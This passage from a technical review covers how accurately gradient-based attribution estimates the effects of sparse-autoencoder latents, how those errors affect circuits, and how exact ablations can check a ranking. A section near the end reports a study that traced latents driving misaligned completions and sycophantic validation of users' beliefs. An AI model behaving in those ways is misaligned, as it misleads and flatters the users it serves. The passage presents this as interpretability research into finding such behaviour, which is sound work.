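| Random entering latents added to the standard graph | 0.185 |
| Unchanged activations | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than assuming no change. Using the exact activations was almost as bad, so errors in predicting them can't be the main cause. The test omits the change in the error term. In the five-latent example, the swap removes 2.0 times B's decoder direction and adds 2.1 times C's. If the two directions are at right angles, the SAE's reconstruction moves by 2.9, although the model's activation vector may have moved only slightly. The error term moves the other way and cancels the excess. If the researcher holds the error term at its old value, the whole change in the reconstruction reaches the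 model. On the public TopK pairs, the change in the reconstruction from entering and leaving latents was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation vector.

The error term should be held constant at the site of the ablation, but the ablation changes the error terms in later layers. Marks and colleagues include edges into error terms in their graphs, which capture this change to first order. With the selection frozen, the predicted changes in the latents and the error term at a site add up to the predicted change in the activation vector, so freezing the selection doesn't distort the estimate of $u$'s total effect on the output. It can, however, attribute that effect to the wrong downstream latents, or to the error term instead of a newly active latent.

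The same omission also makes predictions that pass through several SAEs inaccurate. Li predicted the latents at layer 5 from an intervention at layer 3. Passing only the decoded latents through layer 4 gave a median error of 0.884 with the standard graph, and 0.996 even with exact activations at layer 4. Carrying the change through both blocks as an activation vector, and encoding it only at layer 5, gave 0.053. A researcher who wants the total effect of a latent on one several layers later would do better to use this second method, which leaves out the SAEs in between.

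The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs. Li had planned a second task, in which the model repeats an earlier sequence of words, but dropped it because Pythia-70M preferred the right answer on only 44% of the trial prompts.

### The time an exact answer takes

Computing the exact effect on the next layer's latents requires rerunning only one transformer block, so gradients save less computation here than they do for effects on the output. Li timed 48 interventions at one position of Pythia-70M on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and exact recomputation took 2.9. The standard graph took 10.2 milliseconds, so the derivatives accounted for nearly all of the margin graph's time. Exact recomputation was still faster at 768 interventions. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph became faster than exact recomputation at 192 interventions.

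These timings cover small models, adjacent layers and a single position. Estimates may be more worthwhile for latents many layers apart, where an exact run has to go through every block in between. But for adjacent layers, a researcher who only wants to know how a few dozen ablations change the next SAE's latents has little reason to estimate the changes instead of computing them exactly.

The frozen selection also makes it harder to compare graphs from different SAEs. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers from several random starting points and rewrote the latents of one SAE as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of the first graph's squared edge weights when the combinations could use all of the second SAE's latents, but 47% when they could use only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. So two graphs of the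 same computation can look different because similar latents fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead changes the model so that one latent's effect on another's encoder score becomes linear. Its latents come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from that block's input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder then replaces the MLP blocks, producing a "replacement model".

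For a given prompt, two things still make this model nonlinear between latents, the attention weights and the normalization. The method fixes both at the values they had on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, also adds an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the unperturbed output is the original model's. A latent's effect can now travel only along the residual stream and through attention heads that copy information with fixed weights. Every step is linear, and the edge is

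$$A_{u \to d} = f_u \sum_s e_d \cdot J_s\, v_u^{(s)}.$$

Here $v_u^{(s)}$ is the direction that $u$ adds to the MLP output at layer $s$, and $J_s$ maps a change at that layer to the resulting change in the input of $d$'s encoder, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes. The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer latent writes to several of them. The calculation treats the outputs of later latents as constants, so there are no effects through intermediate latents to subtract.

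In the frozen model, setting $u$ to zero while holding the other latents fixed lowers $d$'s encoder score by exactly $A_{u \to d}$, however large $f_u$ is. The score is linear in $f_u$, so integrated gradients are unnecessary. However, $d$'s activation can change by a different amount if the ablation changes whether $d$ is selected. The graph also omits inactive latents. For example, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes effects only between nonzero latents, error terms, input tokens and output logits.

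The greater loss is the effect of latents on attention weights. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to a position whose contents would add 2.0 to $d$'s score at full weight, and $u$ supplies 0.8 of that 2.0. The head adds $0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.0$ to the score. With the weight frozen, ablating $u$ lowers this to $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$, a fall of 0.4. But if the head attended to that position because of $u$, the ablation might also lower the weight to 0.1. The head would then add only $0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.12$, a fall of 0.88, and the graph would leave out more than half of that fall. A latent that only directs attention, and supplies none of the information the head copies, gets no edge for that role.

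*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this omission by explaining attention patterns through interactions between latents and adding the result to the graphs. If a head's query and key are each approximately a sum of contributions from latents, their dot product, the attention score, is a sum over pairs of latents, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. An ordinary edge connects one latent to one other, so it can't represent a pair's joint contribution to the score.

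### Testing the graphs in the original model

An edge can be exact in the replacement model but inaccurate for the original model. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's outputs on ordinary text, and it may do so through a different computation that responds differently to an ablation. Ablating latents in the frozen replacement model would not reveal this, because the result would match the graph by construction. The ablation has to be done in the original model, where attention, normalization and the MLP outputs can all change in response.

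Ameisen and colleagues validated their graphs by changing latents in the original model and comparing the downstream changes with the graphs' predictions. The *circuit-tracer* library lets researchers run the same kind of check by setting latents to chosen values and observing the output.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. It ablates one source latent at a time in the original model, measures how far a target latent moves, and compares this with the influence that the graph predicts over all routes between the two. The paper considers the agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found for a language model, though it notes that the tests differ. It reports correlations, which don't test whether the predicted sizes are right, and the linear correlation depends mostly on a few very influential pairs. These results give more support for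 using a graph to find the strongest connections than for reading an edge's weight as the size of an effect.

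## How estimation errors change a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues build a sparse feature circuit by keeping the nodes (latents and SAE error terms) whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and then the edges that exceed a second, lower threshold. In their circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause, the thresholds are 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Once the thresholds are applied, each latent is either in the circuit or out of it, and the size of its score no longer matters.

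### From a wrong size to a wrong member

Suppose a latent has a true effect of 0.25, but the estimate is a third of that, about 0.083. The latent falls below the cutoff of 0.1 and drops out of the circuit along with all its edges. A latent with a true effect of 0.9 stays in the circuit despite the same proportional error, because its estimate is still 0.3.

Small errors can also change many of the circuit's members if weak latents outnumber strong ones. Suppose 86 latents have true effects above a cutoff of 0.1, and halving the cutoff doubles that number. If estimates can be off by 20% in either direction, any latent with a true effect between 0.083 and 0.125 can be wrongly included or excluded. About 34 latents lie in that range. Averaging over prompts reduces this problem when the errors are independent, since a hundred prompts shrink the average error tenfold. Averaging does not remove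 an error that has the same direction on every prompt, such as an underestimate that affects a whole layer.

A uniform underestimate preserves the ranking of latents, so lowering the threshold compensates for it. Errors that vary by layer are worse. In this invented example, three latents are in an early layer and three are in a late one.

| Latent | True effect | Estimate, all layers three times too small | Estimate, only the early layer three times too small |
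|---|---|---|---|
| Early A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Early B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Early C | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Late D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Late E | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Late F | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

A cutoff of 0.2 on the true effects selects the circuit A, B, C and D. With the uniform error, lowering the cutoff to 0.07 selects the same four. With the error in the early layer only, the four highest scores belong to A, D, E and F, and no cutoff selects the right circuit because C now has the lowest score of all.

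The cutoff that Li and Subramani use has the same weakness. They keep the highest-scoring 10% of latents on each example, so multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which latents they keep, but a factor that varies by layer can.

### Why single effects do not add up across a circuit

Thresholding selects latents one at a time, but a test of the circuit ablates everything outside it together. The earlier examples of redundant and cooperating latents showed that the effects of ablating two latents separately need not sum to the effect of ablating both. The same is true of latents in sequence. If an early latent fully determines a later one, and the later one determines the metric, adding their effects counts the same contribution twice.

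Omitting an early latent can therefore harm a circuit more than you would expect from the latent's own score. If the estimate understates the early latent's effect and the circuit keeps only a later one, the test overwrites the early latent, which changes the later one. The metric then falls to its fully ablated value even though the circuit contains a latent with the largest possible effect. Similarly, the smaller verb-agreement circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from one-pass estimates failed partly because they lacked the connection into the first MLP block.

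The number of pairwise interactions also grows faster than the number of latents. A thousand latents form 499,500 pairs. Suppose ablating any one latent lowers the metric by 0.01, and each pair has an interaction of $+0.00002$, which is 500 times smaller than a single latent's effect. The single effects sum to $-10$ and the interactions to $+9.99$, so ablating all thousand latents changes the metric by only $-0.01$. If the interactions had the opposite sign, the total would be almost $-20$. Each interaction is so small that checking latents or pairs individually would not show that the interactions matter.

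Even with perfect estimates and no interactions between latents, a threshold can discard most of a behaviour. Suppose ten latents have effects of 0.2 each and another thousand have effects of 0.004 each, all in the same direction. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps only the ten, so the circuit explains a third of the total effect.

### What the faithfulness tests found

Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

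$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric when every node outside the circuit $C$ is set to its mean value, $m(M)$ is the average for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average when every node is set to its mean value. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

Marks and colleagues tested circuits on four kinds of sentence, using prompts they had not used to choose the nodes. Fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE circuits explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because some of their nodes are error terms, which are whole vectors and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error terms and neurons are not comparable. When they removed the residual stream's error terms from the circuits,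 performance dropped severely.

The circuit they annotated by hand is less faithful. They set the threshold at 0.1 to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. If the metric were 4 for the full model and 0 for the fully ablated model, it would be 0.84 for this circuit. This result seems to conflict with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour. However, that claim summarizes all four kinds of sentence, while the 86-node circuit is for one of the harder kinds, in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb.

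Neither result provides much evidence about the one-pass estimate. Marks and colleagues chose the nodes with integrated gradients. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, so leaving out an important latent before layer 2 could not lower the score. They excluded earlier components because these mostly respond to specific tokens, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit, so there was no reason to expect those components to carry over. This also exempted the early residual stream and the first MLP block, where the one-pass estimate was worst.

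### What faithfulness can reveal about a ranking

Low faithfulness shows that the circuit lacks something the model needs under that ablation, but it doesn't identify the missing latent or show whether an inaccurate estimate excluded it.

High faithfulness is limited evidence that the estimates ranked the latents correctly. If the effects of the six latents above add up, the four with the largest true effects account for 83% of the total. The four chosen by the layer-dependent estimates still account for 68%, even though two of them are wrong. A researcher who saw only the 68% figure could not tell that a better circuit of the same size existed.

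Two mistakes can also cancel. If a circuit omits one latent that raises the metric by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, its faithfulness is unchanged. Leaving latents that don't matter intact in the circuit doesn't lower the score either, and a circuit of 50 latents gets the same score however they are ranked within it. Testing circuits of many sizes, as *MIB* does, recovers some information about the ranking, because a latent ranked too low lowers the score of every circuit too small to include it.

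The complementary test, completeness, involves ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the behaviour survives, the circuit has missed another route to the answer. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few nodes eliminated Pythia's performance, while ablating neurons took hundreds to have the same effect. This shows that those few nodes matter, but not that the circuit is complete. When latents act in sequence, ablating one is enough to stop the behaviour, so a circuit containing only that latent would pass. Breaking verb agreement takes far fewer nodes than reproducing it, so a circuit can do well on completeness with a faithfulness as low as 0.21.

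### A larger model and its early layers

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Each prompt demonstrates a task with examples, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The 23 tasks include antonyms, translation and capitals. Each node is a latent at one type of token, such as the arrows or the example answers, and its score is the sum of the one-pass estimates over all tokens of that type.

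Kharlapenko and colleagues checked the scores by ablating the nodes one at a time and correlating the measured effects with the estimates at each layer. The correlation was fairly low before layer 6 of 18. For latents on attention outputs and in transcoders, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. This adds to the evidence that estimates are less accurate at early layers, but they suggest that the quality of their SAEs, the complexity of the tasks or the summing over tokens could also be responsible.

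They searched for circuits only in layers 10 to 17, because of the poor estimates and because early layers mainly process individual tokens. They write that Marks and colleagues left out early layers for the same two reasons, but Marks and colleagues mention only the second when they explain their faithfulness test.

Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, with zero instead of the mean as the reference value. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated only layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes achieved the same score. The number of nodes needed depends heavily on how much of the model the test leaves intact, so 0.6 over two layers is a much weaker result than 0.6 over eight. Eliminating the behaviour took several hundred nodes, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed only a few.

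Leaving out the early layers keeps their bad estimates from distorting the ranking, but the circuit then begins halfway through the computation. It can show how a latent that detects a finished pair of antonyms influences a latent that prepares the next one, but not how the model identifies the words themselves.

### Whether better estimates give better circuits

If estimation error were the main reason circuits are poor, more accurate estimates should produce better circuits. The comparisons so far mostly involve attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. The earlier results from *MIB* and from Hanna and colleagues showed that integrated gradients along the input path tend to give better circuits than the one-pass estimate, but they don't consistently predict single effects better.

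Hanna and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring edges, in lists of up to 200, with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On a task where the model must give a later year, integrated gradients recovered both the nodes and the edges of the known circuit better than the one-pass estimate. On a task where it must choose between two names, the two methods recovered edges about equally well, and integrated gradients found nodes better at first but slightly worse towards the end of the list. The known circuit for the name task leaves out MLP blocks, so Hanna and colleagues excluded them too, including the first MLP block, which is one of the places where a one-pass estimate is most likely to go wrong.

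Faithfulness and overlap with a known circuit measure different things. A circuit can contain 95% of the known edges and still be unfaithful because it lacks one that everything else depends on. It can also be faithful by using edges that the original researchers overlooked.

More accurate estimates of single effects don't always give better circuits. GIM's circuits did well on *MIB*, although its estimates for the most influential heads were worse than the ordinary gradient's. A faithfulness test ablates many units jointly, so an estimate that reflects their joint effect is more useful than one that is accurate only for each unit alone. Mask optimization searches directly for a set of components to keep, which may also explain why it is among the best methods on *MIB*, along with attribution.

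Some of the errors also seem to be noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition run on *MIB*, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective. Both strategies reduce errors that vary between methods or samples, but they would help less with an underestimate that all the methods share.

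Li and Subramani measured how much circuits depend on the estimator. For six tasks and five models, they built one set of circuits with integrated gradients along the input path and another with the version of RelP that freezes the attention weights. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found by either method, or 16% for MLP neurons. By comparison, the component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% when both were built with integrated gradients.

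Some of this disagreement comes from the two methods estimating different quantities, not from error. Li and Subramani take RelP's gradient on the contrasting prompt, which approximates the effect of inserting original activations there, while integrated gradients average over mixtures of the two prompts.

The neuron circuits nevertheless scored almost the same when Li and Subramani ablated them. Their measure, necessity, is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy. It was 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.50 for RelP. Two largely different selections of neurons can therefore do about equally well on this test, so a good score is weak evidence that either ranking is right. For components, the scores differed widely, at 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.11 for RelP.

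### Consistency and specificity of latent circuits

Li and Subramani then repeated the study with Gemma Scope latents in Gemma-2-2B. They asked whether the same latents recur across examples of a task, and whether ablating a task's circuit harms performance on that task more than on others. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

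They scored the latents on 1,000 examples per task and listed the top 10% for each example, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 latents. A task's circuit contains the latents listed for at least half the examples. They tested it on 200 other examples by setting those latents to zero while holding the error terms fixed. The table shows the results for circuits found with integrated gradients. Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits, as a percentage of normal accuracy.

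| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Latent circuits behave much like neuron circuits but are about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. Most of their advantage over neurons in reuse across examples comes from addition, where 41% of an example's latents recur but only 4% of its neurons. On Boolean logic and the science questions, only 2 to 5% of latents recur. When Li and Subramani required a latent to be in the circuit for three quarters of the examples, reuse fell to 8.4% or less on every task.

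Estimation error could account for some of this inconsistency, since noisy scores can put a latent near the cutoff on the list for one example and leave it off for another. But exact effects might be almost as inconsistent, because a question about magnets and a question about frogs probably involve different latents. Li and Subramani ruled out SAE size as an explanation. With 65k latents per layer instead of 16k, reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks and fell slightly on the third. They did not compare the scores with exact ablations of single latents, so their results can't separate noise in the estimates from real differences between examples.

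Ablating the circuits did serious damage on four tasks, with a necessity of 0.57 to 0.75. Part of the measured effect may come from the choice of control. The random latents only had to receive a score on one of the thousand training examples, while every circuit latent appeared on the list for at least half of them. Many of the control latents may therefore have been inactive on the test prompts, and setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. Control latents that fire as often as the circuit latents would test the ranking more strictly.

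Necessity was near zero on the other two tasks. This is unsurprising for Boolean logic, because the model answered only 51% of the two-way questions correctly before any ablation. On the name task, the model always chose the right name, even after Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents in the task's circuit. But when they instead ablated the top 10% of latents for each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which reduces its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ between examples.

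The estimates seem to have found influential latents on each example, but the circuit left out those that did not recur across examples. The comparison is not quite even, since each example's own list is at least four times as long as the shared one. Selection and testing also differ, because the scores estimate the effect of swapping in values from a contrasting prompt, while the test sets latents to zero. Li and Subramani repeated the component and neuron tests with mean values instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions, but they did not repeat the latent tests this way.

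Ablating another task's circuit also reduced accuracy on the four affected tasks by 26 to 31%, while ablating their own circuits reduced it by 55 to 100%. By contrast, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that ablating the top nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 had little effect on other tasks unless they were closely related, such as two kinds of translation. The circuits in that study covered only later layers, which may contain fewer latents that every task depends on.

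### Poor circuits that accurate estimates would not repair

David, in a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a negative result from applying the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small. The project aimed to explain single predictions in full. For each of five prompts, such as "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great", David found the latent with the highest score for the next token and checked which tokens it promoted. These matched the model's top prediction for only two prompts, where the predictions were a closing parenthesis and the word "question". Even for those two, most of the latents with the strongest edges into the top latent had no clear meaning.

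The standard was demanding. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", where the model predicts "Jordan", the top latent promoted various surnames that go with "Michael". David counts this as a miss, but such a latent could well have a large true effect, with other latents narrowing the choice to "Jordan". The test measures whether a person can read an explanation off the graph, and that might not be possible even if every effect were estimated perfectly. The post doesn't compare the estimates with exact ablations. David blames dictionaries that describe each layer separately instead of the estimates, and expects cross-layer transcoders to do better.

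The choice of dictionary can limit a circuit in other ways. On a separate track of *MIB*, which tests whether a method can locate a variable the model uses in a task, SAE latents did no better than neurons. If no latent corresponds to the relevant variable, even accurate estimates can only rank the wrong units. The choice of metric matters too. Kharlapenko and colleagues first scored only the last pair in each prompt, and latents relevant to the task often received strongly negative scores on the other pairs. They suspected that copying from earlier examples mattered more than solving the task for the last pair. They got better results by including every pair except the first.

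Links can also be wrong when the method finds associations rather than effects. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its circuits of SAE latents include spurious correlations, such as a link between a latent for hunger and thirst and one for words ending in "-self". SAE error terms and compensation by later layers make ablation results harder to interpret, whichever method was used to select the latents.

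To isolate the effect of estimation error, a researcher can build two circuits with the same number of latents on the same prompts, ranking the latents by estimates for one and by exact single ablations for the other. If the exact ranking gives a much more faithful circuit, estimation error is the problem. If both circuits are equally poor, the cause is something else, such as the dictionary, the threshold or interactions between latents. The exact ranking may not give the better circuit, just as exact patching did not always beat the one-pass estimate in the tests by Syed and colleagues.

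## Checking a ranking with a limited number of exact ablations

Ranking every latent by exact ablation takes thousands of runs, which the estimates were meant to avoid. A few hundred exact ablations can still show how reliable a ranking is, if they include some latents with low estimates.

### Ablate the top, then sample the rest

If a prompt has 20,000 active latents, a typical number for Li and Subramani's setup on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher can rank them by the absolute value of their estimated effects, ablate the top 200 exactly, and re-rank those 200 by their measured effects. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. She can also ablate 300 latents drawn at random from the other 19,800, to look for any that missed the top 200 because their effects were underestimated. This takes 500 runs in total, instead of the 20,000 needed to ablate every latent.

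All 500 ablations must use the same reference value, token positions and metric as the gradient estimate, with the SAE error term held fixed. Otherwise, a difference between the estimated and exact effects could come from the change in intervention instead of the gradient approximation.

She also needs to set a threshold for what counts as a miss before she samples. One option is the 50th-largest measured effect among the top 200, so that any latent above it belongs in the top 50. She can check the end of the list to see whether 200 was enough. If 12 of the last 50 latents still exceed the threshold, more such latents probably lie just below the cut, and she should continue down the ranking before sampling.

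A researcher with many prompts has to choose between checking average effects and checking each prompt separately. Kramár and colleagues found units that mattered only on prompts containing a particular name, and averaging over prompts hides such units.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose none of the 300 sampled latents exceeds the threshold. If a share $p$ of the remaining latents did exceed it, the chance of finding none in 300 draws would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the missed share is about 1%. For a sample of $n$ latents, with $n$ larger than about 30, the bound is close to $3/n$, a result called the rule of three. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug does not cause the effect.

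A 1% bound on the remaining 19,800 latents still allows up to 198 misses. The top 200 contain 50 latents at or above the threshold, so even if a sample of 300 turns up no misses, the top 200 may contain only a fifth of all the latents that meet the threshold. The true number of misses may well be zero, but 300 ablations can't establish that. Lowering the bound to 20 missed latents would take a sample of nearly 3,000. To have a 95% chance of catching a single missed latent, the researcher would have to ablate 95% of the remaining latents.

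If one of the 300 sampled latents exceeds the threshold, the best estimate is 66 missed latents in total, and the upper bound rises to about 310. She can also report the largest effect in the sample. Whatever its value, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the remaining latents have a larger effect.

### Stratifying by layer and activation size

In a plain random sample, most ablations fall where misses are least likely. Because estimates tend to be worse at early layers and for large changes in activation, the researcher can group the latents by layer and by the size of the change relative to the length of the activation vector, then sample the risky groups more heavily.

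In this invented example, a tenth of the latents in each half of the model change a lot. The plain sample has the expected number of latents from each group. The bounds are for samples with no misses, and use the exact formula $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ because the rule of three is too loose for a sample of 15.

| Group | Latents | Plain sample | Missed, at most | Stratified sample | Missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
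| Early layers, large change | 990 | 15 | 179 | 150 | 20 |
| Early layers, small change | 8,910 | 135 | 196 | 50 | 518 |
| Late layers, large change | 990 | 15 | 179 | 50 | 58 |
| Late layers, small change | 8,910 | 135 | 196 | 50 | 518 |
| All | 19,800 | 300 | 197 | 300 | 526 |

The bound on total misses is smaller than the sum of the group bounds, because if every group had many misses, the sample would almost certainly have included some of them.

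Stratifying makes the bound for the riskiest group nine times tighter but loosens the overall bound. Suppose the estimates miss 30 latents, all in early layers and with a large change. The plain sample has a 37% chance of containing at least one of them, and the stratified sample has a 99% chance. If the 30 are in late layers and have a small change, the stratified sample's chance is only 16%. The uneven sample helps if the researcher is right about where the estimates fail. If she doesn't know where they fail, she should sample each group in proportion to its size, which guarantees that every group is represented and leaves the overall bound almost unchanged.

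An uneven sample also has to be weighted. Each sampled latent in the first group represents 6.6 latents, and each one in the large groups represents 178. If six of the 150 sampled in the first group exceed the threshold and no others do, the estimate is 40 missed latents. Without weights, the estimate would be 6 out of 300, or 396 latents. After such a result, it makes sense to ablate the remaining 840 latents in the first group.

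*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug safety researchers commonly apply the rule of three separately to age and gender groups. Each bound fails up to 5% of the time, so the confidence that four of them all hold is only about 81%. Replacing $3/n$ with $4.4/n$ in each bound restores 95% confidence that all four hold.

### Ablating random subsets

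Testing a random sample of latents one at a time can bound how many the ranking missed, but not how large a missed effect could be. Kramár and colleagues propose a test that bounds the size. In each run, they patch a random subset of the units outside the top of the ranking. After many runs, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contained a given unit with that of the subsets that didn't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates the unit's own effect, and a statistical test uses it to set an upper bound on that effect.

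Every run provides information about every latent, but the effects of the other latents add noise. If $N$ latents have a root-mean-square effect of $\sigma$ and their effects add up, the noise in each latent's estimate after $m$ runs is about $\sigma\sqrt{N/m}$. With 19,800 latents, $\sigma = 0.005$ and 300 runs, the noise is 0.04. A missed latent with an effect of 0.2 would stand out, whereas 300 single ablations would have only a 1.5% chance of including it. A latent with an effect of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise.

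The test fairly early found the unit with the largest effect among those missing from AtP*'s top 1,024 on a single pair of prompts. On a larger set of prompts with no big miss, the bound kept shrinking with more runs. The test covered neurons and attention units, and it may work less well for latents that interact strongly. For example, two redundant latents show an effect only when the same subset contains both. Small subsets reduce the bias from interactions but are less likely to contain both latents.

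### Guided-AP

Exact ablations also show the errors in the gradient-based estimates, and a researcher can use these errors to correct the estimates for latents she hasn't ablated. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which does this for neurons and attention heads. The paper leaves SAE latents to future work.

The method keeps the true effect $T_i$ of each unit it measures and adds a correction $c_i$ to every other estimate:

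$$\tilde{T}_i = \begin{cases} T_i & \text{if measured,} \\ \hat{T}_i + c_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On a single prompt, the correction is the same for every unit in a layer. Zhang and colleagues allow 256 exact measurements per layer. They sort the units by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight random units from each. The correction is the median error of the estimates for these 64 units. They use the other 192 measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

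The correction should use the median error because a few units with huge errors can distort the mean. If five errors are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.090, their median is 0.002 but their mean is 0.020, which would overcorrect almost every unit. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total test error. The errors of individual components also correlated strongly between the calibration and test prompts, so the calibration prompts could have been used to choose which components to measure.

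Zhang and colleagues tested the single-prompt version on neurons in three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. The baseline used the same running time to ablate the units with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was lower than the baseline's by 17 to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B. But there was little error to remove. In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the errors of the uncorrected estimates added up to 1.4–1.8% of the total effect size, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7–1.2%. There is more error to correct for latents in the same model, where Guo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.57 between estimates and true effects.

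The correction does little for the ranking. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate cannot change the order of two estimates with the same sign, and both Guided-AP and its baseline already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP is therefore useful for improving estimated effect sizes, but it doesn't replace a search for missed latents.

When Zhang and colleagues took the correction from the 256 units with the largest estimates instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on one Gemma task. The lesson for the search for misses is that errors at the top of a ranking are a poor guide to errors further down. Drawing the representative units at random worked about as well as drawing them from groups. That doesn't count against stratifying the search, because a median depends on typical errors, while a search has to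 find rare ones.

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each unit from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried this on attention heads in two Qwen models, using 1,600 exact measurements from 50 prompts per task. When they averaged effects over new prompts, the corrections lowered the error by 75 to 79% on factual completion. The corrections gave no clear gain on subject–verb agreement, and they raised one model's error by 52% on the task of choosing between two names. The researchers suspect selection bias in that case, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

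The method would need some changes for latents. The sample must include only active latents, because under zero ablation the inactive ones have no error and would pull the median to zero. The savings would also be smaller, since 20,000 active latents spread evenly over 26 layers is about 770 per layer, and measuring 256 per layer would be a third of all possible ablations. In the neuron tests, samples of 32 units worked about as well as samples of 64, and 32 per layer would take 832 ablations. Corrections learned from earlier prompts would often be unavailable, since many latents fire on only a few examples of a task.

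### Tracing misaligned completions at OpenAI

To find latents behind misaligned completions, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to choose a hundred candidates from about two million latents, then tested only those. They could not measure every latent's effect because each measurement meant sampling many completions from the model and having another model grade them.

For latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, their score is

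$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\nabla_{x_t} L \cdot v_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot v_i\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a given completion and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the component of $x_t$ along $v_i$ returned to its average. If the slope of the loss in that direction is $-0.1$ and the component is 3 above average, the score is $+0.3$, so the direction was making the completion more likely. They ranked the latents by how much this score differed, on average, between paired misaligned and harmless completions, and kept the top hundred. They note that the approximation is poor where the gradient lies on a plateau, but they used it without a correction.

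They then steered with each candidate latent, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see whether misbehaviour declined and adding it to a well-behaved model to see whether misbehaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the completions. Many candidates had effects outside the range observed for random latents.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies, which covered broad misalignment and undesirable validation of users' beliefs. It also induced each behaviour more strongly than any other candidate chosen by attribution or activation difference. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They call it the "provocative" feature because it promotes tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming" and makes the model's writing aggressive.

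The agreement at the very top is good evidence that the ranking can find influential latents. The study used the random latents as a reference for judging the candidates, and it gives no bound on how many influential latents the ranking missed. A tight bound would be hard to get for a dictionary of this size. Even if none of 300 random latents had a strong effect, as many as 1% of the two million latents, or 20,000, could still have one.

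### The token position can change the result

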